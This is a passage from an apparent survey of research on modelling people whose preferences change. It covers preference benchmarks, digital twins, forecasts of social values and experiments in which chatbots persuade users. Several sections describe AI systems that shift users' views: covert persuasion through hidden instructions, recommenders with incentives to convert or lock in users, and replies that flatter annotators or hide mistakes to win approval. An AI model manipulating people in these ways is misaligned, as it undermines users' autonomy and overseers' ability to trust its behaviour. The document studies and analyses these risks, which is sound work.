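The annotators had to choose which preference described the user after the event. Their agreement shows that the new preference is usually the best guess if something changed, but not that the event was a good reason to expect a change. By the study's measure, more than four in five events left people's preferences roughly unchanged.

Suppose a woman who likes stories tells her assistant that she has been promoted. Before considering the details, the assistant might put the chance that her preferences changed at 15%. If they did change, it might have an 85% chance of guessing the new one, which is about how often a single annotator agreed with the key. Switching is then the better guess only if

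0.85 × p > 1 − p

where p is the probability of a change. This requires p to be above 0.54. To raise the probability from 0.15 to 0.54, the details of the promotion would have to be nearly seven times as likely if her preferences had changed as if they had not. A passing remark about a promotion is rarely that informative. The chance that any one preference changed is also lower than 15%, because the events that did change people moved only 2.6 of the six ratings on average.

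Changed preferences are the subject of 59% of the benchmark's questions, a much higher share than in real life. A model that expected change only as often as it really happens would lose marks. The test might also reward a model for assuming that a promotion always changes someone's preferences, which could annoy its actual users.

Keeping the old preference can be sensible when an assistant has heard only about a promotion, but not once the user has started asking for plans. In 91 of the 200 sampled questions, the user had shown the new preference in a conversation after the life event. Even on these, GPT-6 Astra was right only 35.2% of the time and Gemini 4 65.9%. When the life event was the only evidence, they scored 20.2% and 51.4%.

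A fairer test would include events that leave the user's preferences unchanged, as often as such events occur in life. It would also let the model ask the user a question, for a small penalty. An assistant that suspected a change could then ask, "Would a plan help, or a story?", which would let researchers distinguish it from one that had noticed nothing.

### Changing political views in a group

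Political views differ from a taste for stories partly because people form them in the company of others. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce this social influence. They used an earlier experiment in which 341 people rated how true they found statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve language models went through the same steps in the role of each participant. This makes them simple digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would.

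The twins matched the real participants poorly. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and the participants' was 0.31. The models' revisions to their ratings were only weakly correlated with those of the people they were imitating.

To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues calculated the correlation between two quantities:

others' average rating − own first rating

own second rating − own first rating

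It was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. The six models that didn't reason before answering averaged 0.47.

Noise can produce such a correlation without any conformity. Someone who gives an unusually high first rating by chance will probably give a lower second one, which makes both quantities negative. If all ratings were random and everyone saw the same average, the correlation would be about 0.7. Proma and colleagues set the models to answer more randomly than usual to get more varied responses, which may have inflated the models' apparent conformity. Researchers could measure the effect of noise by asking people and models for a second rating without showing them anyone else's.

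The twins were also given little information about their participants, only demographic details and scores on five personality traits. They had none of the participants' opinions, so each twin had to generate a first rating and then revise it. Suppose a participant starts at 4 on the scale from 0 to 4, sees an average of 2 and moves to 3. A twin that starts at 0 and follows the same rule, moving halfway to the average, will end at 1, so its rating changes in the opposite direction. Giving each twin the participant's real first rating would test revision more directly.

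All 12 models were also open models that the researchers could run themselves, with 1.7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They were well behind the best models of 2026, so the weak match with individuals may not hold for newer models with richer data.

In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, much more information, including each Twitter user's writing style, contacts and past stubbornness. The model's errors in predicting users' later opinions about COVID-19 and the 2020 American election were less than half those of the best traditional mathematical model. But the researchers measured opinion by how positive or negative a tweet sounded. A gloomy tweet about hospital deaths could come from someone who strongly supports vaccination, so the model may have been predicting users' mood rather than their opinions.

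### What a score against two-week consistency hides

The best-known digital twins had far more to go on. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. As Kinzinger and Hartmann explain in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' score was

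twin's accuracy / person's own consistency after two weeks

A twin's score is the share of a person's answers it gets right, divided by the share the person repeats when asked again. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and their twin gets 66% right, the twin scores 0.83. On questions from the General Social Survey, twins built from interviews also averaged 0.83. Twins given both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86, and twins given only demographic details scored 0.74.

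Dividing by consistency makes sense if the changed answers are noise, since no twin could predict them. But the formula doesn't distinguish a considered change of mind from a slip. Suppose one woman changes a fifth of her answers because she is tired, and another changes a fifth because she has been reading and arguing. Both are 80% consistent, so the formula sets the same standard for both twins, although the second woman's changes might have been predictable. A twin could score a perfect 1.0 without predicting any changes, because it only has to be wrong as often as the person was inconsistent, and it could be wrong about different questions.

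Two weeks is also too short for most people to rethink their views, so the test mainly shows how well a twin describes someone at one time. Even this accuracy can depend very little on personal data. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that in a study by Peng and colleagues, twins with a detailed profile scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins with only demographic details scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Most of the accuracy therefore came from general patterns in how people answer.

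### Twins tested on later surveys

A better test of change is to build a twin from someone's old answers and compare its answers with the person's later ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this with a long-running panel of Dutch households. The best twins built from answers given before 2023 exactly matched 54% of people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023, compared with 48% for a model with no personal information.

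That is a modest gain, but this part of the study didn't directly test whether the twins could predict changes in people's answers. The twins were based on people's answers to one-off surveys on other subjects, not their earlier answers to the questions being predicted. Because the panel repeats its regular questions, the twins could be compared with a rule that copies each person's previous answer. That rule would be hard to outperform, since most survey answers vary around a stable baseline. A twin would show skill only if it could predict which people were about to depart from their earlier answers.

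Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, came closer to testing this. They asked 1,034 American adults the same five questions about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. On each question, 68% to 85% of people gave exactly the same answer four weeks later. They built a simulated version of each person from the first survey, then updated its answers using only public news. The model's training data ended before the survey began, so it couldn't have included the results.

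The period included a fall in share prices and the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. The simulation predicted very well how groups would move apart, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without shares. Across 14 such comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93. Without the three comparisons that involved party, it was still 0.77.

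For individuals, the correlation between predicted and actual change was only 0.089 after adjusting for their first answers. This was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explained less than 1% of the variation. A statistical model trained on the actual outcomes, and given psychological and financial details as well, reached only 0.168. Much of the change in individuals' answers was probably noise or came from private events that no survey recorded.

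Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual noise cancels out. If random ups and downs typically move one person's score by 20 points, they will move the average of 500 people by less than one point, so a real shift of five points will be easy to see. But an assistant that serves Ana can't tell from her group's average whether she is one of the people who changed. The questions were also about the economy, so people may have mostly updated their beliefs rather than their preferences.

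Another 2026 study, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), suggests that twins' predictions depend little on current events. Zhang and Ma built twins of people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They then changed the date in the prompt, described what was happening at the time or made up events. For three of the four models, accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point, although the models usually recognised the date and events. The fourth became slightly less accurate when given a past date or false events. A twin that doesn't respond to events may still predict well when most answers are stable, but it will miss the changes of mind that events cause.

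Some simulated people have the opposite fault and change their answers for no reason. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people asked the same question ten days apart moved to the other side of the scale 8.1% of the time. Existing kinds of simulated respondents, run on a Qwen model, did so 14.9–18.1% of the time even though no time had passed. On a Gemma model, nearly every kind switched less often than people did. How often simulated respondents appear to change their opinions therefore depends partly on the model, and a researcher should measure this rate before interpreting any change as a revision.

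### Forecasting shifts in public values

Groups are easier to predict than individuals, so some researchers have asked whether language models can forecast how a society's values will change. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of the World Values Survey, from about 2006 to 2018. They divided people in China and the United States into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and trained models to predict each group's most common answer in the last round.

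One model scored 54.1% on American groups when given only a description of each group. When it was trained on earlier rounds and given each group's previous answer, it scored 76.1%, and adding major news events raised this to 80.2%. But the study doesn't compare these scores with simply repeating the previous answer. If four groups in five kept the same majority view, repeating it would score about as well. The models were also released years after the last round, so their training data may have included its results.

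In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) asked an older OpenAI model to predict Americans' answers to 16 General Social Survey questions in 2024 from their answers in 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 answers. However, the model's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have learned about most of the changes from reports of surveys after 2010.

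Ghenis therefore ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a range of 66–72%, but the actual figure was 55%. Assuming no change from 2021 would have halved the error. The prompt gave figures only up to 2021, so it left out the 2022 figure of 61%, which was an early sign that the rise had stopped.

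The fall appeared among Democrats, independents and Republicans and in every age group, and it reached ten points among people under 30. Ghenis nevertheless suspects it is mostly temporary. He points out that the survey had moved online, which can change answers to sensitive questions, and that the subject was prominent in a heated election year. He also thinks a three-year dip is weak evidence that a rise lasting almost half a century has ended.

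He may be right, but a forecaster who treats every rise as a trend and every fall as noise can never be shown wrong about the direction. A fair test would state in advance what counts as a failure. GPT-4o's forecast for 2030 is 66%, with an 80% range of 57–75%, so a figure near 55% in that year would be strong evidence that the fall was real. The ranges call for caution, though, because across 17 questions GPT-4o's original 80% ranges contained the 2024 answer only 59% of the time. Ghenis widened the later ranges to compensate.

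An assistant would learn little about its own user from even an accurate forecast of this kind, partly because a national share can rise through cohort replacement alone. If a model correctly predicted that support for animal welfare rules would grow by ten points in a decade, Ana might be one of the new supporters, or she might still vote as she does now.

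## Evidence that AI systems change the views they measure

The studies described so far treat a preference model as an observer of people's choices. But an assistant also talks to the person whose preferences it learns, and a recommender picks much of what that person reads. If such a system changes someone's views and a developer then refits the model to that person's latest choices, the model will record the system's own effect as the person's preference.

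### Two rounds of refitting

Imagine Ana uses a news app that estimates her chance of backing the animal welfare rules from her latest choices, and selects articles to match. At first her difference in scores is −0.8 and her chance is 0.31, so 69% of the articles she sees oppose the rules. Suppose each percentage point above 50% in the majority side's share of articles moves her difference by 0.02 towards that side. The first mix is 19 points above 50%, so it lowers her difference to −1.18 and her chance to 0.24. The developer refits the model, the share of opposing articles rises to 76%, and the second round lowers her difference to about −1.7 and her chance to 0.15.

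With an even mix of articles, she would have stayed at 0.31. But after each refit the model describes her choices correctly, so the developer can't tell from its accuracy that anything is wrong. Her record looks the same as that of a woman who turned against the rules on her own. A forgetting factor would make the problem worse, because it gives the least weight to the choices she made before she installed the app.

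The strength of the effect in this example is invented. Researchers have used experiments, records of real use and simulations to study how much real systems change people's views.

### Short conversations with persuasive chatbots

The clearest evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from randomised experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, covering 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

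In the first experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that effect remained, about 3 to 4 points. A developer who refitted a preference model the day after such a conversation would therefore record a change more than twice as large as the one that remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that giving the chatbots personal information about people added only 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5. The best strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. So some of the change probably came from people updating their beliefs, not from their preferences drifting. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

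In another team's 2024 experiment, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The team ran similar trials on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs and on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that a chatbot usually raised support for its candidate by 2–3 points, about a third of which remained after a month.

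Published accounts disagree about which American voters moved more. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters moved 2.3 points towards Harris, but *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. In both accounts, the largest shift was about four points.

Science News also reports that chatbots had little effect when they argued for a candidate the person already supported. This counts against the invented example, in which the app mostly shows Ana articles she already agrees with. But committed supporters may have had little room to move on a scale that stops at 100, and a six-minute conversation is different from two rounds of selected news.

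The refitting problem concerns people's choices, so effects on behaviour matter more than effects on reported opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour too.

All these experiments measured brief, deliberate persuasion, and participants in the voter trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The results therefore show what a chatbot can do in a persuasive conversation, but not how often such conversations happen when people use an assistant for their own purposes.

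### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a setting closer to everyday use. They built their own assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks before being randomly assigned to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's recorded view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

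Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively. The 95% range for the covert effect starts at about zero, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. But adjusting for the people who never heard the assistant's argument only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

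The timing of the surveys favoured the open chat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. If the open chat's effect had faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, roughly as GPT-4o's did, it would have been 0.14, still four times the covert effect. Among the quarter of participants whose conversations offered an opening to mention the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. These participants were not a random subset, but the larger effect among them suggests that some of the effect had faded for the others.

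A developer who looked only at average support for basic income could have missed even a large effect. The assistant argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters, so the changes would partly cancel out. Velez and colleagues could detect the changes because they recorded each person's view beforehand and measured movement towards the side the assistant argued.

The small effect is reassuring about one hidden instruction on one subject, but it is less informative about a recommender that selects most of what someone reads, on every subject, for years. None of these experiments involved refitting a model to people's changed opinions and letting it choose what they saw next, so they didn't test the full feedback loop.

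### What conversations in real use reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. The study looked for "disempowerment", which includes false beliefs, actions that conflict with a person's values, and distorted value judgments, which do not authentically reflect the person's own values.

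Someone's authentic values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. Value judgments can be distorted when users hand moral questions over to the assistant. In a severe case, a user might ask more than 40 times whether they are a good person, or say they trust the assistant's judgment more than their own. Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

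A conversation counted as an actual distortion of values only if the user took on a value from the assistant and then regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. The classifier's instructions excluded "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on the assistant's view, makes it their own and feels that it represents their values. They treated "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion. When the evidence was unclear, the classifier had to answer "unknown".

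Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortions of values among the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that some may have gone undetected, since a distortion counted only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A more serious problem is that the definition excludes anyone whom an assistant has completely won over. Such a person has nothing to regret, so the classifier would treat the change as learning. Ana would probably say she had decided against the welfare rules herself, even though the news app had shifted her view. The test can identify whether people endorse or disown a change, but not whether the change was induced or was their own revision.

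The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier evidently flagged some actual distortions of values in this set, because the paper reports that users approved of them less often than average. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer who trained a preference model on these ratings might therefore reward the assistant for making people's moral judgments for them.

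A test of an existing preference model gave a milder result. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies that the preference model scored highly. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

Usage data also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what the same people would have concluded after talking to a friend or to nobody. For example, the potential for disempowerment rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have caused the rise, users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

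### Simulating a recommender before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would influence users' preferences before anyone uses it. They train a model on records from earlier recommenders to infer a user's current preferences from past recommendations and choices. The model then simulates the user's next choice under the new recommender, adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. To isolate the recommender's influence, the developer compares the predicted preferences with those the same users would develop if they saw items at random.

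The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. A third did the same but was also rewarded for choosing items that users would have liked under their starting preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random items. The table shows total engagement, calculated with three sets of preferences.

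| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for other preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A model refitted to users' latest choices would produce results similar to the first column, where the ordinary long-term recommender looks best. But when judged by users' starting preferences, that recommender's recommendations had slightly negative value.

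In practice, a developer would have to rely on the learned model's estimates. For the ordinary long-term recommender, these totalled 8.91 across the three columns, but the true total was 6.33. The estimates therefore made this recommender, the most manipulative system, look safer than it was, although they still ranked it below the version with credit for other preferences.

The simulation cannot show that real recommenders change people this much, because Carroll and colleagues wrote the rule for how preferences changed. They also made users more predictable in two regions of the range of possible preferences, which gave the long-term recommender an incentive to steer people there. The method also has to assume how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this. Random items are not a neutral baseline either, because in the simulation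 they shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the two ordinary recommenders.

### Separating induced change from a person's own revision

The most direct way to measure a system's influence is to withhold it from a random group of people. Suppose the news app gave a random half of its users an even mix of articles and the other half its usual selection. If people who started like Ana stayed at 0.31 with the even mix but fell to 0.15 with the selection, the selection would have caused the drop of 0.16.

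A record of people's views before they used the system shows that Ana changed but not why, so it cannot replace this comparison. It does make the comparison much more precise. The estimate of the covert effect in the eight-week experiment had a standard error of 0.018. A simple comparison of two groups of that size would have had a standard error of about 0.04, and would have needed almost five times as many people to reach the same precision. The difference probably comes mostly from adjusting for earlier answers.

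Both groups should also answer the same questions equally often, because asking can change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If only the users shown selected articles were asked to choose between cheap food and welfare rules every week, the developer could mistake the effect of choosing for the effect of the articles.

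Such an experiment gives an average over many people, so it cannot show whether the app changed Ana. An assistant could get closer by randomising over topics for her alone. If they discussed 40 questions, it could give its views on 20 chosen at random and privately record what it would have said about the rest. If her answers moved towards its views more on the 20 questions where it shared them than on the others, it was influencing her. Alternating weeks with and without opinions would work less well, because persuasion can last for a month and would carry over into the weeks without them. Randomising over topics would still estimate only the assistant's average influence on Ana, not its part in her change of mind about chickens.

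A change can also be both induced by the app and a person's own revision. If the app shows Ana a sound study she would otherwise have missed, and she thinks it over and changes her mind, an experiment that withholds articles will attribute the change to the app. A second experiment could help here, run after people have changed their views. The developer could tell a random half of them how the app selected their articles and show them the strongest articles it left out. If this half moved back towards their old views much more than the others did, the change had depended on the selection. If they kept their new views, they more likely revised them for reasons they could defend.

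## Which of a changing person's preferences an AI system should serve

Knowing what someone wanted at every moment doesn't settle what an AI system should do for her. Carroll and colleagues show this with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but if it complies, it breaks an instruction she gave because she expected to make such a request.

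The case gets harder if the assistant can change Alice's preferences. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely glad of the help, but when she gave the first instruction, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

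### A decision process in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The ordinary version, which is standard in reinforcement learning, consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds a parameter θ, which stands for the person's current state of mind and determines which reward function they have now. The transition rule becomes

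P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

so an action can change the person as well as the world.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps taken when the person had a different one. For example, Alice's worried and carefree reward functions can both score the salads she orders when worried and the burgers she will order when carefree. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, somebody must decide which reward functions should count.

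Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more fact about the world, and using a single reward function that depends on it, still either leaves that decision open or makes it implicitly, by scoring each step with the preferences the person has at that step.

### Why adding up satisfaction favours changing Bob

Their main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him one, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original outlook. The rewards are as follows.

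| | Leave Bob alone | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, the totals depend on who does the scoring.

| Policy | Scored by original Bob | Scored by converted Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show him theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

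In the last column, Bob hates the first conspiracy theory he is shown, so it scores −100. He is a convert by the time he sees the other nine, which score 100 each. Over two steps, converting him would total 0 points, less than the 20 from leaving him alone, but over three steps it totals 100 against 30. A recommender that maximises this sum will therefore convert Bob, even though nobody designed it to spread conspiracy theories.

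An influence incentive is a feature of a system's objective that makes changing the person's preferences part of the optimal strategy. Carroll and colleagues define the incentive as present if every optimal strategy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

Adding the two Bobs' scores makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, and nothing in the data guarantees that. A defender of the sum could object that original Bob should have scored the first step at −1,000 if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that he would then be raising his score to outweigh the convert's, and the convert could raise his own in reply, and so on without end.

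In another of their examples, a person's two selves agree that they would rather be left alone than influenced. The first self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the second gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, but influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the second self scores both options higher. The policy with the highest total therefore goes against the wishes of both selves.

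### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Besides Bob, their examples include Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it, which he isn't doing now, but he would hate the life if he became a poet. The table shows the best policy for each man under each objective, assuming Bob starts with his original outlook and the interaction lasts more than two steps.

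| Objective | How it scores a course of action | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences held at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Convert | Push until the last step |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step by the preferences he would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push |
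| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that don't alter how his preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present preferences | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | No possible self may do worse than if the system did nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

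Final reward is attractive because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives no weight to the earlier selves, so it favours converting Bob even if the interaction lasts only one step. Carroll and colleagues liken this to how developers train chat assistants, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters them or hides its mistakes can win their approval by changing the state of mind in which they judge it.

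Initial reward seems safer, because a system scored only on a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them. This works for Bob if he starts with his original outlook, but if he starts as a convert, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one and to win him back if he loses interest. This is lock-in, in which a system holds someone to preferences they might otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the model on Bob's latest views may not help, because if the system has kept him in his beliefs, he will express them again.

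Maximising initial reward can also change the person's preferences as a side effect. Derek's initial self gives high scores to a life of poetry, so the best policy pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though it turns him into someone who scores every day of it at −10.

Natural-shifts reward allows people to develop, but only as they would have done without the system. Derek would have stayed ambitious and frustrated without it, so the result for him is the same. Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence, which would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot pointless, since people use them in order to change.

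Myopic reward gives a system no incentive to change Bob's preferences for the sake of later reward, but a system that starts with a Bob who is already converted will still show him theories. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how much watch time it was expected to add to that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best long-term policy even though it never plans beyond the next video.

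Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but it gives no help in picking them.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, has two requirements. The policy must score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Also, no other policy that meets this first requirement may be better under one of those reward functions and worse under none. ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future selves disagree about which career is better, but all of Taylor's selves, present and future, agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the system must leave him alone.

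Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life. The problem grows with the system's abilities, because every self the system could bring about has a veto. For example, a system persuasive enough to turn Alice into a raw-food fanatic must get the fanatic's consent before it orders her a cooked dinner.

No formula based only on the numbers can avoid these failures. Carroll and colleagues give the same rewards as Bob's to a second example, Diana, who is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana wants it to leave her alone, but when energised, she wants it to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from conversion would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though others would call that paternalism. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, any rule that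 protects Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. A fuller description of their lives would distinguish the two cases, as Carroll and colleagues admit, but somebody would still have to decide which details matter.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove that every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon changes the person if the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, however small the difference. The theorem covers deterministic problems with two reward functions, in which a person who changes never changes back.

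An AI system that plans further ahead has more reason to change someone's preferences, because the loss from changing them is temporary while the gain continues. Suppose a news app can give a reader tastes that are easier to satisfy, but only by annoying her for 100 days. Her satisfaction falls by 5 points a day during that time and is half a point a day higher afterwards. Making up the 500 lost points takes another 1,000 days, so an app that planned five years ahead would start, but one that planned a month ahead would not.

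Short horizons can also create influence incentives, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system that optimises only for the next step always chooses the misleading headline, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. A developer can therefore remove some influence incentives by shortening the horizon and others by lengthening it, but no horizon is sure to remove them all.

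### How an assistant's memory could hold people back

Lock-in doesn't require a system that plans. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants remember what they used to value. Conditions in the model change steadily, and users adjust their values towards whatever suits the new conditions. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. In the simplest case, with one user, the user trails behind the changing conditions by

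(α + λ) / (λ × w) time steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience.

The simulations set λ to 0.1 and w to 0.05 by default. With these values, a user whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles this lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.4 raises it to 100. If the assistant with a pull of 0.4 updates four times as fast, the lag falls to 40 steps.

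The user may not notice, because the assistant's estimate of their preferences lags behind them by 1 / λ steps, or 10 at the default rate, however strong the pull is. To someone who is 100 steps out of date, the assistant therefore seems to understand them nearly as well as ever, and in the model they keep using it.

Tomašev and colleagues chose the strength of the pull instead of measuring it in real users. Their model also assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best and that experience leads people towards it, so in the model anything that slows people down does harm. This assumption is reasonable for habits that help people cope with a new technology, but much less so for the weight Ana puts on animals, which she can't check against experience.

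### What philosophers say about changing selves

Philosophers debated these choices long before AI assistants existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed the present-aim theory, under which what is rational for you to do depends on what you want now, with no special weight for what you will want later. An assistant that made a new plan each day on this basis would refuse Alice her burger on Monday and order it on Friday. Under the rival self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her life as a whole, which requires a way to compare what she wants at different times.

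If future desires count, it isn't obvious why past ones shouldn't. Parfit considered someone who in his youth longed to write poems later in life, whether or not he would still want to then. Now that the desire has gone, most people would say it gives him no reason to write poems. But they would not say the same of every past wish. In another of Parfit's examples, which closely resembles Alice's, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land. He signs a document that will give it to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else.

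The promise gives his wife a reason to refuse. But the older man could say with equal conviction that the young idealist was never the real him. Treating either one as the true self already assumes whose wishes should prevail.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Before the event, they can't judge how much they would value the outcome, and the values they would use to judge it are about to change. Paul concludes that the usual method of rating outcomes and weighing them by their probabilities fails for such choices. Tomašev and colleagues infer from this that an assistant anchored to someone's current values may keep them from experiences that would have changed those values.

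An assistant with millions of users could tell Ana how similar people felt after having children. But those people judge parenthood by the values it gave them, just as converted Bob approves of his conversion, so their satisfaction can't show someone who doesn't yet share those values that the change is worth making.

Richard Pettigrew (2019) thinks that rational choice can survive such changes. In his view, a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Suppose Ana's assistant has to act for both the Ana who preferred cheaper food, with a score difference of −0.8, and the Ana who came to prefer the welfare rules, with a difference of +1.2. If p is the weight of the earlier self, the average is

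−0.8 × p + 1.2 × (1 − p)

This is positive unless p exceeds 0.6, so with equal weights the assistant should favour the rules.

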